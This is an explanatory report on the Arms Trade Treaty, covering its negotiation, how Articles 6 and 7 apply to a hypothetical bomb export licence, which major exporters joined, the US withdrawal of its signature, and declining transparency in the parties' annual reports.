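The new test for atrocities, based on what the exporter knew instead of its purpose, was probably the most important gain. Under the July wording, a government that sold rifles to an army it knew to be massacring civilians could have answered that its purpose was to make money. Amnesty International USA's *Arms Trade Treaty Consensus Blocked, But Success Only Delayed* singled out this change as an improvement. Russia complained that the exporting state would be the judge of what it knew.

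Sustainable development was the clearest loss, but the clause covering it was already weak. The July draft listed it among five concerns that exporters need only "consider taking feasible measures" to avoid. In March, negotiators moved gender-based violence, organised crime and diversion into firmer duties and left corruption and development out of the export criteria. Iceland's delegate thanked 100 delegations for backing the rule on gender-based violence. The Holy See objected that naming only one kind of violence slighted people attacked for their race or religion.

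Supporters gained little on ammunition. Most states had wanted the treaty's general scope to include it, but the United States resisted. The treaty does not specifically require exporters to assess the risk that ammunition will be diverted, which Wood and Abdul-Rahim attribute to the insistence of the United States and some other negotiators. Nor does it require states to include ammunition in their records or annual reports. The treaty also does not explicitly ban arming non-state groups, although governments as different as those of Brazil, India, Russia and Syria had asked for such a ban.

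The option of a vote may have contributed to these gains, since a president who can fall back on one has less need to satisfy the last few objectors. Woolcott, however, says that consensus remained the goal throughout and that the text was as strong as it could be while still holding the conference together. The extra months of preparation may have mattered as much, because delegations arrived in March knowing in detail what the July draft said and how it affected their interests.

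### A broad treaty or a strong one

The choice of procedure reflected a disagreement about what the treaty was for. Some governments thought it would be worth little without the major powers and were willing to weaken it to keep Russia and China involved. Egypt's ambassador told Zughni and Kimball in August 2012 that the treaty's value depended on universal adherence, "including from major arms exporters and importers". China's delegate argued in the Assembly that a treaty concluded without consensus could not become universal.

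The other camp wanted strong rules even if those powers stayed out. Acheson (2012) wrote in *A pause for reflection* that the July draft was much weaker than the treaty envisaged by those who began the process. Reaching Critical Will (2013), the disarmament programme that published her editorial, noted that the last weapons treaty the UN had adopted by consensus was the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell complained that the consensus rule forced supporters to compromise with states that showed little interest in joining.

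TSM Worldwide, a consultancy, blamed the failure of both conferences on "overdone advocacy" by an "Oslo faction" of states, led more or less by Norway, Austria and Mexico, and their NGO allies. This explanation does not fit the objections of March 2013 very well. Softer human rights criteria would have met North Korea's complaint and part of Iran's, but Iran and Syria also wanted prohibitions that the text lacked.

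Russia and China both abstained, so the compromises did not win their votes. The compromises may have kept them from objecting in the conference room, where an objection from either would have made it much harder to present the blockers as a fringe. But the vote did not reliably predict who would join. China, which had abstained partly because it opposed adoption by vote, later acceded. The United States voted yes and signed, but has since announced that it will not become a party, and the gap it wanted in the ammunition rules remains. On this evidence, the second camp had the better argument, at least about concessions to particular states.

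### Why supporters stayed in the UN

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had avoided the consensus rule by leaving the forum that used it. Talks on both weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, had failed to produce a ban. Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2007 then invited willing states to negotiate separately, in what became known as the Ottawa and Oslo processes. Each process produced a treaty in less than a year and a half, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty took more than six years from the Assembly's first resolution.

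A group of willing states can make a ban work among themselves, because each member destroys its own stockpile whatever other states do. Export rules lose much of their effect if the main sellers are absent, which made the UN more attractive for a regulatory treaty. A treaty among willing states would still have had some weight, because Britain, France and Germany had all been ready to adopt the July draft. Isbister and Tricot O'Farrell say the key players preferred the UN, but that the possibility of leaving it "concentrated minds" and kept the talks moving.

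They also think that the 2013 vote may discourage states from obstructing future negotiations, because a state that blocks consensus now risks losing its veto. Egypt called the vote "a dangerous precedent", while China and Pakistan insisted that it set no precedent. A powerful state that wants to keep its veto next time can refuse to take part unless the mandate rules out a later vote in the General Assembly, much as the United States made consensus its condition for taking part in 2009.

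## What must a government do before it approves an arms export?

Under the Arms Trade Treaty, the exporting government makes each licensing decision, but it must follow a fixed order of steps. It checks whether the treaty prohibits the export outright, assesses the risk, considers measures to reduce it, and refuses the export if an "overriding risk" remains. The negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving the most important words undefined, so two governments with the same evidence can follow every step and reach opposite decisions.

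In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer asks its government, a State Party, for a licence to sell 500 guided bombs to the air force of a country fighting off an invasion. That air force has hit two markets and a hospital in occupied towns. Investigators disagree about whether its pilots aimed at civilians or took too little care to avoid them.

### Does the treaty cover the goods?

Article 3 of the treaty covers the ammunition and munitions that its eight categories of arms fire, launch or deliver. That includes these bombs, because combat aircraft deliver them, even though bombs are not a category of their own. The seller must therefore control their export and apply both the prohibitions of Article 6 and the risk assessment of Article 7. The text reads "ammunition/munitions", and New Zealand found the slash unclear, so it declared that the term means both.

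Article 4 also covers parts and components, but only in a form that would let the buyer assemble a weapon in one of the eight categories. A kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one produces a munition, not an aircraft or a missile, so Article 4, read literally, does not cover it unless the seller treats the kit itself as a munition.

National definitions of the larger weapons must cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary system for reporting transfers, described when the treaty entered into force in December 2014. The Small Arms Survey warned that the treaty could become outdated as new types of weapon appear. Governments may use broader definitions. According to Beijer (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, about a third of the parties use a broader list drawn up by either the European Union or the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting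 states.

Article 5 requires every party to run a national control system, with a list of controlled items and an authority to administer it. This matters most in countries that had no such system. Beijer points out that arms shipments through some of these countries used to be unregulated, and so were not illegal. The parties' working group on implementation noted in its *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), written for their twelfth annual conference, that many parties still had not adopted a comprehensive control list. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo were still drafting theirs and relied on older firearms and explosives laws in the meantime.

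In most countries, a unit in the defence, foreign or trade ministry examines the application, consults other departments and sends an opinion to whoever decides, often a minister or a committee of ministers. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024) describes this process, drawing on the practice of States Parties, but does not bind them to it. A decision commonly takes 60 to 90 days, but a sensitive case, such as this sale of bombs, can take six months or more.

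### Transfers that a government must refuse

Article 6 contains three prohibitions. The first covers transfers that would break binding UN Security Council measures. These are usually arms embargoes, but according to the guide they also include sanctions on a particular person or company.

The second prohibition covers transfers that would break other international agreements the state has joined. Parties have named the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions among these. If the 500 weapons were cluster bombs, a state that belonged to the Convention on Cluster Munitions would have to refuse the export, while a state outside it could go on to the next test. The Small Arms Survey observes that neither prohibition creates a new duty, because states already had to obey the Security Council and keep their agreements. The sale of guided bombs in the example passes both tests.

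The third prohibition is harder to apply. A State Party may not authorise a transfer if it has "knowledge" at the time that the arms would be used in any of the following:

- genocide or crimes against humanity;
- grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, such as the wilful killing of prisoners of war;
- attacks directed against civilians or civilian objects;
- other war crimes, as defined by agreements the state has joined.

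The treaty does not define knowledge. On the narrow reading, a government must refuse an export only if it actually knows what the buyer will do. The broader reading, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, also covers what the government should have found out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supports the broader reading. It told the parties that a state must refuse if information it has, or could reasonably obtain, gives it substantial grounds to believe such crimes would follow. Switzerland and Liechtenstein have declared a similar understanding, though they refer only to "reliable information" that a state has. Twenty States Parties answered a survey on these terms, and most of them apply the broader standard, according to the working group's guide. Others insisted in the discussions that the treaty requires actual knowledge.

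The practical case for the broader reading is strong, because a seller can almost never be certain what a buyer will do, and a rule that counts only actual knowledge gives officials a reason not to read the reports. The treaty's wording supports it less. "Knowledge" and "would be used" are demanding terms, and the Small Arms Survey traces them to the International Law Commission's rule on assisting another state's wrongful act, which requires the assisting state to be aware of the circumstances. For genocide, a separate duty sets a lower threshold. In a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state can fail in its duty to prevent genocide without being certain that it will happen, if the state was aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger that it would.

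In the example, the seller has no proof of deliberate attacks, so the sale passes this test under the narrow reading. Under the broader reading, the official must look further. A finding that the buyer was careless would not automatically clear it, because the ICRC holds that indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks can, depending on the circumstances, amount to attacks directed against civilians. If she questions the embassy, reads the investigations and still finds the evidence too mixed to give her substantial grounds for expecting war crimes, the application moves on to Article 7.

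Article 6 bans some transfers outright. If any of its three rules applies, the government must stop the transfer, regardless of the benefits of the sale or the buyer's promises. The article covers every kind of transfer, so a country must also refuse to let bombs pass through its port if it knows that the buyer would use them for the listed crimes.

Article 6, unlike a ban treaty, forbids a transfer because of its circumstances, so a government may be allowed to sell a bomb to one air force but forbidden to sell the same bomb to another.

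### Assessing the risk and reducing it

Article 7 sets a lower test because it concerns what the buyer could do with the arms. The official must assess whether the bombs would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. She must also assess whether anyone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of the laws of war or human rights law, or an offence under the conventions on terrorism and transnational organised crime that her country has joined.

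The word "facilitate" widens this test. Some governments told the working group that weapons can facilitate a violation without being fired, for example when their presence intimidates people into submission. The test is also narrower than most earlier export rules in one respect, because they did not include the word "serious".

Beijer stresses that the assessment concerns the effect of a given type of arms, not the general situation in the buyer's country. If a government tortures prisoners, selling it police pistols is therefore more worrying than selling it air-dropped bombs. Guided bombs are harder to judge because their accuracy might spare civilians whom the buyer's unguided bombs would have killed, or might help the buyer hit a hospital it has targeted.

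The treaty requires an "objective and non-discriminatory" assessment that considers relevant factors, including information from the buyer. It does not specify other sources, but governments commonly use reports from their embassies, the UN and non-governmental organisations. Because the same evidence is relevant to several steps, Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* (2026) recommends working through the two articles together.

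Suppose the official estimates a 60 per cent chance that these bombs will be used in at least one serious violation. The treaty does not require a numerical estimate, but using one makes the next steps easier to compare.

The official must then consider whether measures could reduce the risk. The treaty's examples include confidence-building measures and programmes that seller and buyer develop together. Here the buyer offers to train its targeting staff, keep a list of sites that its pilots may not strike, and report every use of the bombs. She lowers her estimate of the risk to 40 per cent.

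That reduction is only a forecast. As Beijer notes, a government decides on a licence at one moment, but such measures may take much longer to work. A certificate of delivery confirms that the bombs reached the right air force, but gives no lasting assurance that the air force will not pass them on. The seller could hold back the bombs until the training is complete, but the treaty does not require this.

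Article 6 makes no allowance for mitigation. If the official had considered her first estimate substantial grounds for believing that the buyer would commit war crimes with the bombs, the broader reading would have required her to refuse the export, whatever the buyer offered.

### What is an overriding risk?

The government must refuse the export if, after these steps, it finds an overriding risk of any of the harmful consequences listed in Article 7. No earlier arms control agreement had used the phrase "overriding risk". Most states that spoke on the point during the negotiations wanted "substantial" instead, according to the Small Arms Survey, but the United States strongly supported "overriding". The United States wanted the treaty to recognise that some transfers strengthen peace and security.

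The treaty's six language versions are equally authentic, but comparing them does not settle the meaning. The Survey translates the Arabic phrase as "high risk", the French and Spanish as "preponderant risk" and the Russian as "absolute risk".

Declarations in the UN's treaty records give two readings of "overriding risk". Switzerland and Liechtenstein understand it to require refusal when harm is more likely than not, even after mitigation, so a 40 per cent chance of a serious violation would not oblige them to refuse the export of the bombs. New Zealand considers that it must refuse whenever there is a "substantial risk". It gives no figure, but a 40 per cent chance would ordinarily count as substantial, so New Zealand would refuse.

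A third reading is that a government should weigh the possible harm against the possible benefit to peace. It may approve the sale despite the 40 per cent risk if it expects the bombs to help repel the invasion, but should refuse if it expects them only to prolong the fighting.

| Situation after mitigation | Switzerland and Liechtenstein | New Zealand | Harm weighed against peace |
|---|---|---|---|
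| 40 per cent chance of a serious violation, large benefit to peace | No duty to refuse | Refuse | May approve |
| 40 per cent chance, little or no benefit | No duty to refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60 per cent chance, large benefit | Refuse | Refuse | May approve |

The Swiss test forbids a sale that would probably lead to a violation, whatever the strategic gain, but it is the most permissive of the three readings when the risk is below half and the sale would do little good. It also does not account for the scale of the harm, so a 40 per cent chance of one unlawful strike and a 40 per cent chance of a massacre both fall below its threshold. None of the readings requires a government to sell, because the treaty sets a minimum and states may be stricter.

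Beijer argues that the text allows governments to weigh the harm an export might do against its contribution to peace and security. Article 7 requires officials to assess that contribution, and the assessment would serve little purpose if it could not affect the decision. He welcomes this as more honest, because most exporting governments already considered the reasons for a sale as well as those against it. The best counterargument is that the refusal clause mentions mitigation and harmful consequences but not benefits. Beijer's view still seems more plausible, particularly because the treaty does not use the word most speakers preferred. A government's declaration of how it understands its duty does not bind the other parties, so they remain free to weigh harm against peace.

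In practice, governments use several standards. In their replies to the working group, they equated an overriding risk with a "substantial" risk, a "clear" risk, a "high" potential for harm, or harm that is "very likely" or "more likely than not". Some described it as a risk that no measure can sufficiently reduce. The term "clear risk" is used mainly by members of the European Union, whose own export rules contain it. The term describes how evident a risk is, so it does not settle the 40 per cent case either.

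The size of the licence can matter as much as the choice of words. Suppose the government split the order into five licences for 100 bombs each, with the same, independent chance of a violation for each batch. If the whole order carried a 40 per cent risk, each licence would carry a risk of about 10 per cent, because a roughly 90 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong, multiplied across five batches, gives about 60 per cent. New Zealand might not consider a 10 per cent risk substantial. A careful official would assess the batches together, but the treaty does not require this.

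Once a government has issued an export licence, its duties weaken. If the buyer bombs a hospital a month later, the treaty only encourages the exporting government to reassess the licence. The prohibition based on knowledge does not apply, because it covers only what the government knew when it authorised the transfer.

### Gender-based violence, diversion and reports

Article 7 also requires the official to consider the risk of serious gender-based violence or serious violence against women and children. No earlier arms transfer agreement had mentioned gender-based violence. But this risk does not by itself compel a refusal, because it appears in a separate paragraph and the duty to refuse covers only the consequences listed in the article's first paragraph.

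A risk of gender-based violence or violence against women and children will often indirectly require a government to refuse an export, since several governments regard most such acts as serious violations of the laws of war or of human rights law. If the buyer's pilots were likely to bomb schools, the official would have to consider the violence against children, but the duty to refuse would come from the laws of war. Control Arms advises governments to consider gender at every stage of the assessment, which avoids treating it as a lesser, separate question.

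Article 11 also obliges an exporter to assess the risk of diversion, meaning that arms might reach unauthorised users, and to consider preventive measures such as checking the companies involved or demanding more documents. The exporter may refuse the licence, but the article does not require this. Because the article leaves out munitions, a seller of combat aircraft and bombs would have to assess the risk of diversion for the aircraft but not, under this article, for the bombs. It still could not ignore that risk, because a militia that obtained the bombs might use them for the violations listed in Article 7.

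The treaty's record-keeping and reporting rules also leave out munitions, so the seller could approve the 500 bombs and never mention them in a treaty report. Each party must keep records of its exports of the eight categories, or of the licences for them, for at least ten years. For small arms, this is weaker than the commitment UN members made in 2005 to keep transfer records for at least 20 years. Article 13 requires each party to report on its national laws and controls within its first year, and on its exports and imports by 31 May every year. A government may omit information that is commercially sensitive or concerns national security.

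### Which gaps were the price of agreement?

No inspectors check whether the official assessed the sale properly, and no international body can overturn her decision or penalise her government. Under the United Nations text, a small secretariat mainly collects reports and helps to run meetings. Article 14 requires each state to enforce its own laws but does not mention criminal penalties. Disputes between parties go to arbitration only if both agree.

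Many states, both exporters and importers, would agree to the treaty only if it had no outside judge. Importers, Beijer explains, did not want an international body to question their threat assessments or their choice of weapons. Exporters wanted to interpret the treaty themselves. Even governments with strict policies wanted this, because they feared that a powerful treaty might force them to approve sales they had refused. The vague wording of Articles 6 and 7 also helped keep these decisions with governments.

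Opposition from Russia, the United States and others led to the weaker rules on munitions, which cover the bombs in the example. Canada objected to a requirement to regulate arms brokers. As adopted, the treaty requires states to take "measures" to regulate brokers under national law, but only suggests registration or written authorisation.

China resisted any explicit mention of gifts and loans, and the treaty contains none. If the seller's government donated the 500 bombs, it could point to that omission and claim that no "transfer" had taken place, but the argument would be weak. The Small Arms Survey reasons that the treaty's exception for arms sent to a state's own forces abroad would be unnecessary if only sales counted. Switzerland, Liechtenstein and New Zealand have declared that gifts, loans and leases are covered.

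Technology is a larger gap. An early draft from 2011 listed technology transfer and manufacture under foreign licence as activities to control, but the final treaty left out both. The company in the example could send the buyer drawings and production software instead of bombs, and the treaty would not require an assessment. The buyer could then make its own bombs for as long as it liked. It is less clear which governments insisted on this omission than on the one for gifts.

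Other limits were not concessions. Neither the campaign nor its government allies had sought to restrict production or possession. The exception for a state's own forces followed earlier discussions about the UN Register, and according to the Survey, negotiators probably included it to remove doubt. Even so, the treaty would not apply if the seller sent its own squadron to fight beside the buyer and kept ownership of the bombs.

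Article 26 forbids States Parties to cite the treaty as grounds for voiding defence cooperation agreements. India had insisted on this clause, but it covers only agreements between States Parties, and India has not joined, so its own agreements are not protected.

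## Which major arms exporters joined, and why did the United States turn away?

Seven of the world's ten largest arms exporters are parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, but all the parties together supply only about 42 per cent of the world's major arms. The United States supplies another 42 per cent. It signed the treaty in 2013, never ratified it, and told the United Nations in 2019 that it did not intend to. One argument for a regulatory treaty is that it can bring in major exporters that would never accept a ban. The Arms Trade Treaty supports this argument only in part, because most of the largest exporters joined but more than half of the world's major arms still come from countries that are not parties.

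### How much of the trade comes from parties

The table shows each large exporter's share of the arms trade for 2021–25 beside its entry in the UN's treaty records. The shares come from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, by George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which uses five-year periods because deliveries vary so much from year to year.

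| Exporter | Share of world exports, 2021–25 (%) | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | Signed 2013, gave notice in 2019 that it will not join |
| France | 9.8 | Ratified 2014 |
| Russia | 6.8 | Never signed |
| Germany | 5.7 | Ratified 2014 |
| China | 5.6 | Acceded 2020 |
| Italy | 5.1 | Ratified 2014 |
| Israel | 4.4 | Signed 2014, not ratified |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | Ratified 2014 |
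| South Korea | 3.0 | Ratified 2016 |
| Spain | 2.3 | Ratified 2014 |

South Korea sometimes appears in lists of non-parties, but it ratified on 28 November 2016.

The seven parties in the table supply about 35 per cent of the world's arms exports. Another twelve parties are among the 25 largest exporters, from the Netherlands with 1.2 per cent to Brazil with 0.3, and they bring the total to 42 per cent. Exporters outside the top 25 supply only about 2 per cent between them, so counting the parties among them would change the total little.

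The parties' share of arms exports would double to about 84 per cent if the United States joined, but would rise only to 49 per cent if Russia joined instead. If both joined, it would reach 91 per cent, and most of the remainder would come from Israel and Türkiye, which have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

These shares change with the market as well as with membership. In 2016–20 the same 19 states supplied about 36 per cent of the world's exports, and Russia supplied 21 per cent. Russian exports then fell by 64 per cent, largely because Russia delivered much less to Algeria, China and Egypt. The combined share of the 19 states and the share of the United States each rose by about six percentage points. The share of exports covered by the treaty has therefore grown since 2020, although no large exporter has joined since China did.

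SIPRI measures the volume of major arms delivered, such as aircraft, warships and missiles, not their price. Its figures are almost no guide to the trade in rifles and pistols, which the treaty also covers. They include weapons that a buyer builds under a foreign licence, which the treaty does not cover.

### Exporters with little to change

Ten members of the European Union account for 27 of the parties' 42 percentage points. The treaty added few duties for these governments because they had been under a legally binding EU code since 2008, with risk criteria much like those the treaty later adopted. An EU representative told the treaty's annual conference in August 2026 that member states still assess licences against binding EU-wide criteria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade*. Member states issued more than 31,000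 export licences in 2024.

The order in which states joined fits this explanation. Seventeen EU members, including Britain, then a member, completed ratification together on 2 April 2014, exactly a year after the General Assembly adopted the text. Several states had also agreed to apply the treaty's prohibitions and risk assessment before it entered into force, which a government can promise only if its existing system can already carry them out. Spain agreed to this on the day it signed.

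Other exporters took longer. Brazil ratified in 2018, and Canada, which had never signed, acceded in June 2019.

Many of the treaty's large exporters joined because it required roughly what they already did. Their membership still has some value, because a later government would have to leave the treaty openly before it could stop assessing arms exports altogether. But their joining is weak evidence that regulation persuades reluctant exporters to accept new limits.

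### China joined, while Russia and India stayed out

China is a better test because it had no EU-style rules to align with the treaty and had resisted parts of the text. It abstained in the 2013 vote and acceded on 6 July 2020, almost a year after the United States notified the UN that it would not join.

China's motives can only be inferred. Joining posed little risk, since no outside body reviews export decisions under the treaty. Membership may also have helped China's standing with African governments, which had wanted a strong treaty. China was the largest supplier of major arms to sub-Saharan Africa in 2021–25.

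The American exit gave China a further opportunity to win diplomatic credit. The Stimson Center, a Washington research group, complained in *Biden's Missed Opportunity on the Arms Trade Treaty* (December 2024) that China was taking leadership roles in the treaty's work while the United States had no influence over it. The timing makes it plausible that China joined to win such credit, but it could have had the same reason to join if the United States had stayed a signatory.

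China has not been an especially open member since it joined the treaty. At the parties' 2021 conference, it promised to submit its initial report on time, according to the Arms Control Association's *ATT Members Highlight Small Arms, Light Weapons*. In 2025 it was among the parties that did not report fully on the previous year's exports and imports, according to an independent monitor cited in ABC Color's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* (2026). Germany and Brazil also did not report fully, so the problem is not limited to reluctant joiners.

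Russia has never signed the treaty. In 2013 it complained that the treaty was too loose on the knowledge test and the arming of non-state groups. These complaints do not fully explain why Russia stayed out, because a party may apply stricter rules than the treaty requires. It seems at least as likely that Russia, which at the time supplied a much larger share of the world's arms than it does now, did not want to assess each sale against human rights criteria, as joining would have required.

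India is not among the 25 largest exporters, so its accession would barely change the calculation. It matters as a buyer, having taken 8.2 per cent of the world's arms imports in 2021–25, second only to Ukraine. India had pressed for a clause protecting defence agreements because a large importer has reason to worry that sellers will cite the treaty to cancel contracts. It also bought 48 per cent of Russia's arms exports in those years, and neither government had duties under the treaty.

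### Why the Senate never approved the American signature

The United States cast the only vote against the treaty process in 2006, under George W. Bush, but reversed its position in 2009, under Barack Obama. When the treaty opened for signature, Secretary of State John Kerry welcomed it and said that it would require strict controls "of the kind the United States already has in place" (Kerry 2013, *US Welcomes Opening of Arms Trade Treaty*). He signed it on 25 September 2013.

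To ratify a treaty, the president also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and in July 2012, 51 senators threatened to oppose this treaty over firearms. Obama did not send it to the Senate until 9 December 2016, six weeks before he left office, and the Foreign Relations Committee took no action on it. Obama probably waited because he expected to lose, although sending the treaty earlier would have forced senators to debate it.

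The most persistent opposition came from the gun lobby, led by the National Rifle Association (NRA). In 2012 its lobbying arm argued that under the draft, an American who bought an Italian shotgun would become an "end user" whose details the government had to record and share with Italy. The NRA considered this a form of gun registration. The concern had some basis, because the treaty covers small arms and the United States imports many of them.

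The adopted text gives the argument much less support. It requires governments to record exports but only encourages them to record imports and end users. The preamble acknowledges lawful ownership of arms for sport and recreation, and each state's right to regulate arms within its territory. In *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a 2023 briefing for Congress, the Congressional Research Service noted that the treaty does not affect sales between private citizens within a country. When New Zealand ratified the treaty, it declared that the treaty puts no new restrictions on taking sporting guns across borders when their ownership does not change.

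These assurances did not end the campaign. When American officials discussed the treaty again in 2021, the NRA called it "the first step towards creating a global firearms registry", in a post that the Washington Examiner quoted. This objection was about what might follow the treaty, so no wording in the treaty could fully answer it. The lobby also did not need to persuade most Americans, because just over a third of senators can block a treaty, and supporters could not get round them as they had got round the veto at the UN.

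### How the United States took back its signature

President Donald Trump announced the exit at the NRA's annual meeting in Indianapolis on 26 April 2019. He said the United States would be "revoking the effect of America's signature" (Abramson and Webb, 2019, *U.S. to Quit Arms Trade Treaty*), and during the speech he signed a request for the Senate to return the treaty. The United States notified the UN on 18 July.

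The administration gave its reasons on the day of the speech, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Defending Our Sovereignty and Constitutional Rights*. It said the treaty could become a platform for threatening the constitutional right to bear arms, and that campaigners were using it to challenge national decisions, such as British arms sales to Saudi Arabia. It also warned that parties could begin proposing amendments in 2020. The risk from amendments was small, because they bind only the parties that accept them.

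The White House had a better argument about other exporters. Russia and China were outside the treaty, and the administration said that rules binding only responsible countries would not affect irresponsible sales. But the United States exported more major arms in 2016–20 than Russia and China combined, so its exit reduced the treaty's reach more than their absence did. China joined the year after the US exit, which weakened the argument further.

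The notice had a limited legal effect because it ended only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. *President Trump “Unsigns” Arms Trade Treaty* (Galbraith, 2019) reports that lawyers commonly take the duty to mean that a signatory must not make its own later compliance impossible or much harder.

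The Heritage Foundation argues in *How the U.S. Should Follow Up Its Unsigning of the Arms* that Article 18 plainly allows a state to unsign a treaty. The Stimson Center objects that international law has no provision for unsigning. Both have a point, because no procedure exists for erasing a signature, but a signatory can end its legal effect by stating that it does not intend to become a party.

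This is also why the UN still lists the signature, dated 25 September 2013, and reproduces the American notice in a footnote. The United States had asked the UN to record its intention not to join, but had not asked it to delete the signature.

American law is less clear on whether the president could do this alone. Galbraith traces the American practice of unsigning treaties to 2002, when the Bush administration sent a nearly identical letter about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. That treaty had never gone to the Senate, but the Arms Trade Treaty was still there when Trump sent his notice. Presidents have asked the Senate to return treaties since 1856, and it has apparently always agreed. In May 2019, Senator Rand Paul introduced a resolution to return the Arms Trade Treaty, but the Congressional Research Service found four years later that the committee had never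 acted on it. The legal question has little practical importance, since no president has to ratify a treaty even after the Senate consents.

### What Biden left undone

Joe Biden promised as a candidate to return to the treaty, and his party's 2020 platform supported it. His administration said it would revise its general policy on arms transfers before deciding on the treaty. It published the revised policy in February 2023. According to the Stimson Center, the policy repeats the treaty's language in many places and sets similar standards but never mentions the treaty.

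Political appointees from the relevant agencies later approved a package for the Senate, but the administration never sent it. The administration also never wrote to the UN to reverse the 2019 notice, which it could have done without a vote in Congress. Officials privately gave Stimson Center researchers and other advocates several explanations, including more urgent business, upcoming elections and the fear that opponents would link the treaty to gun control at home.

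The Senate would very probably have refused to approve the treaty anyway. Völkerrechtsblog's *Now or Never*, written when Democrats held 50 seats, pointed out that they would have needed many Republican votes and thought that support highly doubtful. A letter would have restored only the limited duty of a signatory, and the next president could have cancelled it with another letter. It would still have shown other governments that the largest exporter supported the treaty. Almost the only drawback was a dispute with the gun lobby, and the administration evidently thought that was reason enough not to send the letter.

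The 2019 notice still stands in 2026. The United States has also distanced itself more openly from the treaty in the General Assembly. In 2025 it joined Iran and Russia in requesting votes on all or parts of a resolution about the treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will.

### Did American export practice change?

American exports of major arms rose by 27 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25. George and colleagues found that deliveries to Europe more than trebled, and that a quarter of them were military aid to Ukraine. Exports to the Middle East, where many of the disputes over human rights arise, fell by 6 per cent. The exit from the treaty is not a good explanation for the overall rise, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine and European rearmament would have increased demand even if the United States had remained a signatory.

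The United States also kept its licensing system, under which American law already required government approval for arms exports. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate, he wrote that national controls "already meet or exceed" its requirements. The Trump administration agreed that existing controls were sound but concluded that the United States therefore did not need the treaty. Neither president expected membership to change how officials handled ordinary licences.

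Their shared claim rests partly on the American reading of the treaty's "overriding risk" test, under which a government may weigh harm against benefits to peace and security. Some American sales might have failed the test under New Zealand's stricter reading. But the United States would have interpreted its own obligations, so it could have joined without adopting that reading.

Membership would have mattered more when policy changed. Biden's 2023 standards were a presidential policy, which a successor can replace without consulting Congress or other governments. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to favour buyers that spend heavily on their own defence or occupy strategically important positions, according to Radio Svoboda's *Трамп підписав указ про зміну пріоритетів продажу американської зброї*. Ranking customers does not by itself lower the standard for refusing a sale, and a party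 to the treaty could do it too. But a party would still have to assess each export for the listed harms unless it left the treaty.

A party must also report its exports every year, though it may leave out sensitive information. George and colleagues noted that secrecy about American arms exports to Ukraine increased markedly in 2025, which made reliable estimates difficult.

The American case suggests that an exporter may stay out of a regulatory treaty even when complying would require little change. European governments and the United States all believed they already met the Arms Trade Treaty's main requirements. European governments could ratify it with little opposition at home, while an American president needed two-thirds of the Senate and faced a lobby that treated any international rule on guns as a threat.

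## Has the treaty restrained arms exports, or mainly given them legal cover?

Nobody has shown that the Arms Trade Treaty reduced arms exports to abusive buyers, and it is almost as hard to show that the treaty kept such exports going. Since 2014 governments have suspended some controversial sales and defended others by pointing to their risk assessments. In the best-documented cases, national and European rules influenced the result more than the treaty did. The treaty's effect is easiest to see in the reports governments file, although those have become less informative.

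### What governments report

The ATT Monitor, a research project of Control Arms, checks the annual reports on arms exports and imports that parties must file by 31 May. The main outside check on compliance therefore comes from the coalition that campaigned for the treaty. The ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) found that the reporting rate for 2024 and the share of "meaningfully transparent" reports were both the lowest so far.

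Press accounts of that report gave two percentages, which cover different years. For transfers in 2025, 46 of the 115 parties required to report (40 per cent) did so on time. For transfers in 2024, 26 of 113 parties (23 per cent) filed a report that the Monitor considered meaningfully transparent. The Swiss newspaper Blick distinguished the two years, but ABC Color applied the 40 per cent to reports on 2024 transfers. The Monitor has not yet assessed the detail of reports on 2025 transfers, because it waits a year for late ones.

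Alexandra Marksteiner, a researcher at the Monitor, explained the test at the press launch, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). To pass, a government must publish its report, break the figures down by type of weapon and name its trading partners. It must also say whether the figures are for licences or actual deliveries, and give either the number of items or their value.

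A confidential report fails this test however detailed it is. ABC Color listed China and Brazil among the states that had not reported fully. Both had filed reports for 2024, but on a part of the treaty's website that only other parties can open. In *Status of Reporting*, Nijs (2026) presented the parties with the secretariat's figures, which show how common confidential reporting has become.

| Year of transfers | Filed on time (%) | Filed by the next annual conference (%) | Filed by August 2026 (%) | Confidential, as share of reports filed (%) |
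|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49 | 72 | 87 | 8 |
| 2020 | 44 | 54 | 75 | 35 |
| 2024 | 44 | 64 | 69 | 31 |
| 2025 | 41 | 61 | 61 | 30 |

The secretariat's 41 per cent for 2025 differs from the Monitor's 40 by about one report.

The fall from 87 to 61 per cent overstates the decline in reporting. Governments keep sending in late reports for years, so the figures for earlier years have had longer to rise. By the next annual conference, 61 per cent of parties had reported on 2025, a higher rate than at the same stage for any year from 2017 to 2023 for which the secretariat gives a figure.

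Much of the decline in reporting comes from the treaty's growth into countries that find reporting harder. Of the 61 states that owed a report for 2015, 83 per cent have reported on 2024. Among states whose duty to report began later, the rate is only about half, and many of these states joined without an established control system.

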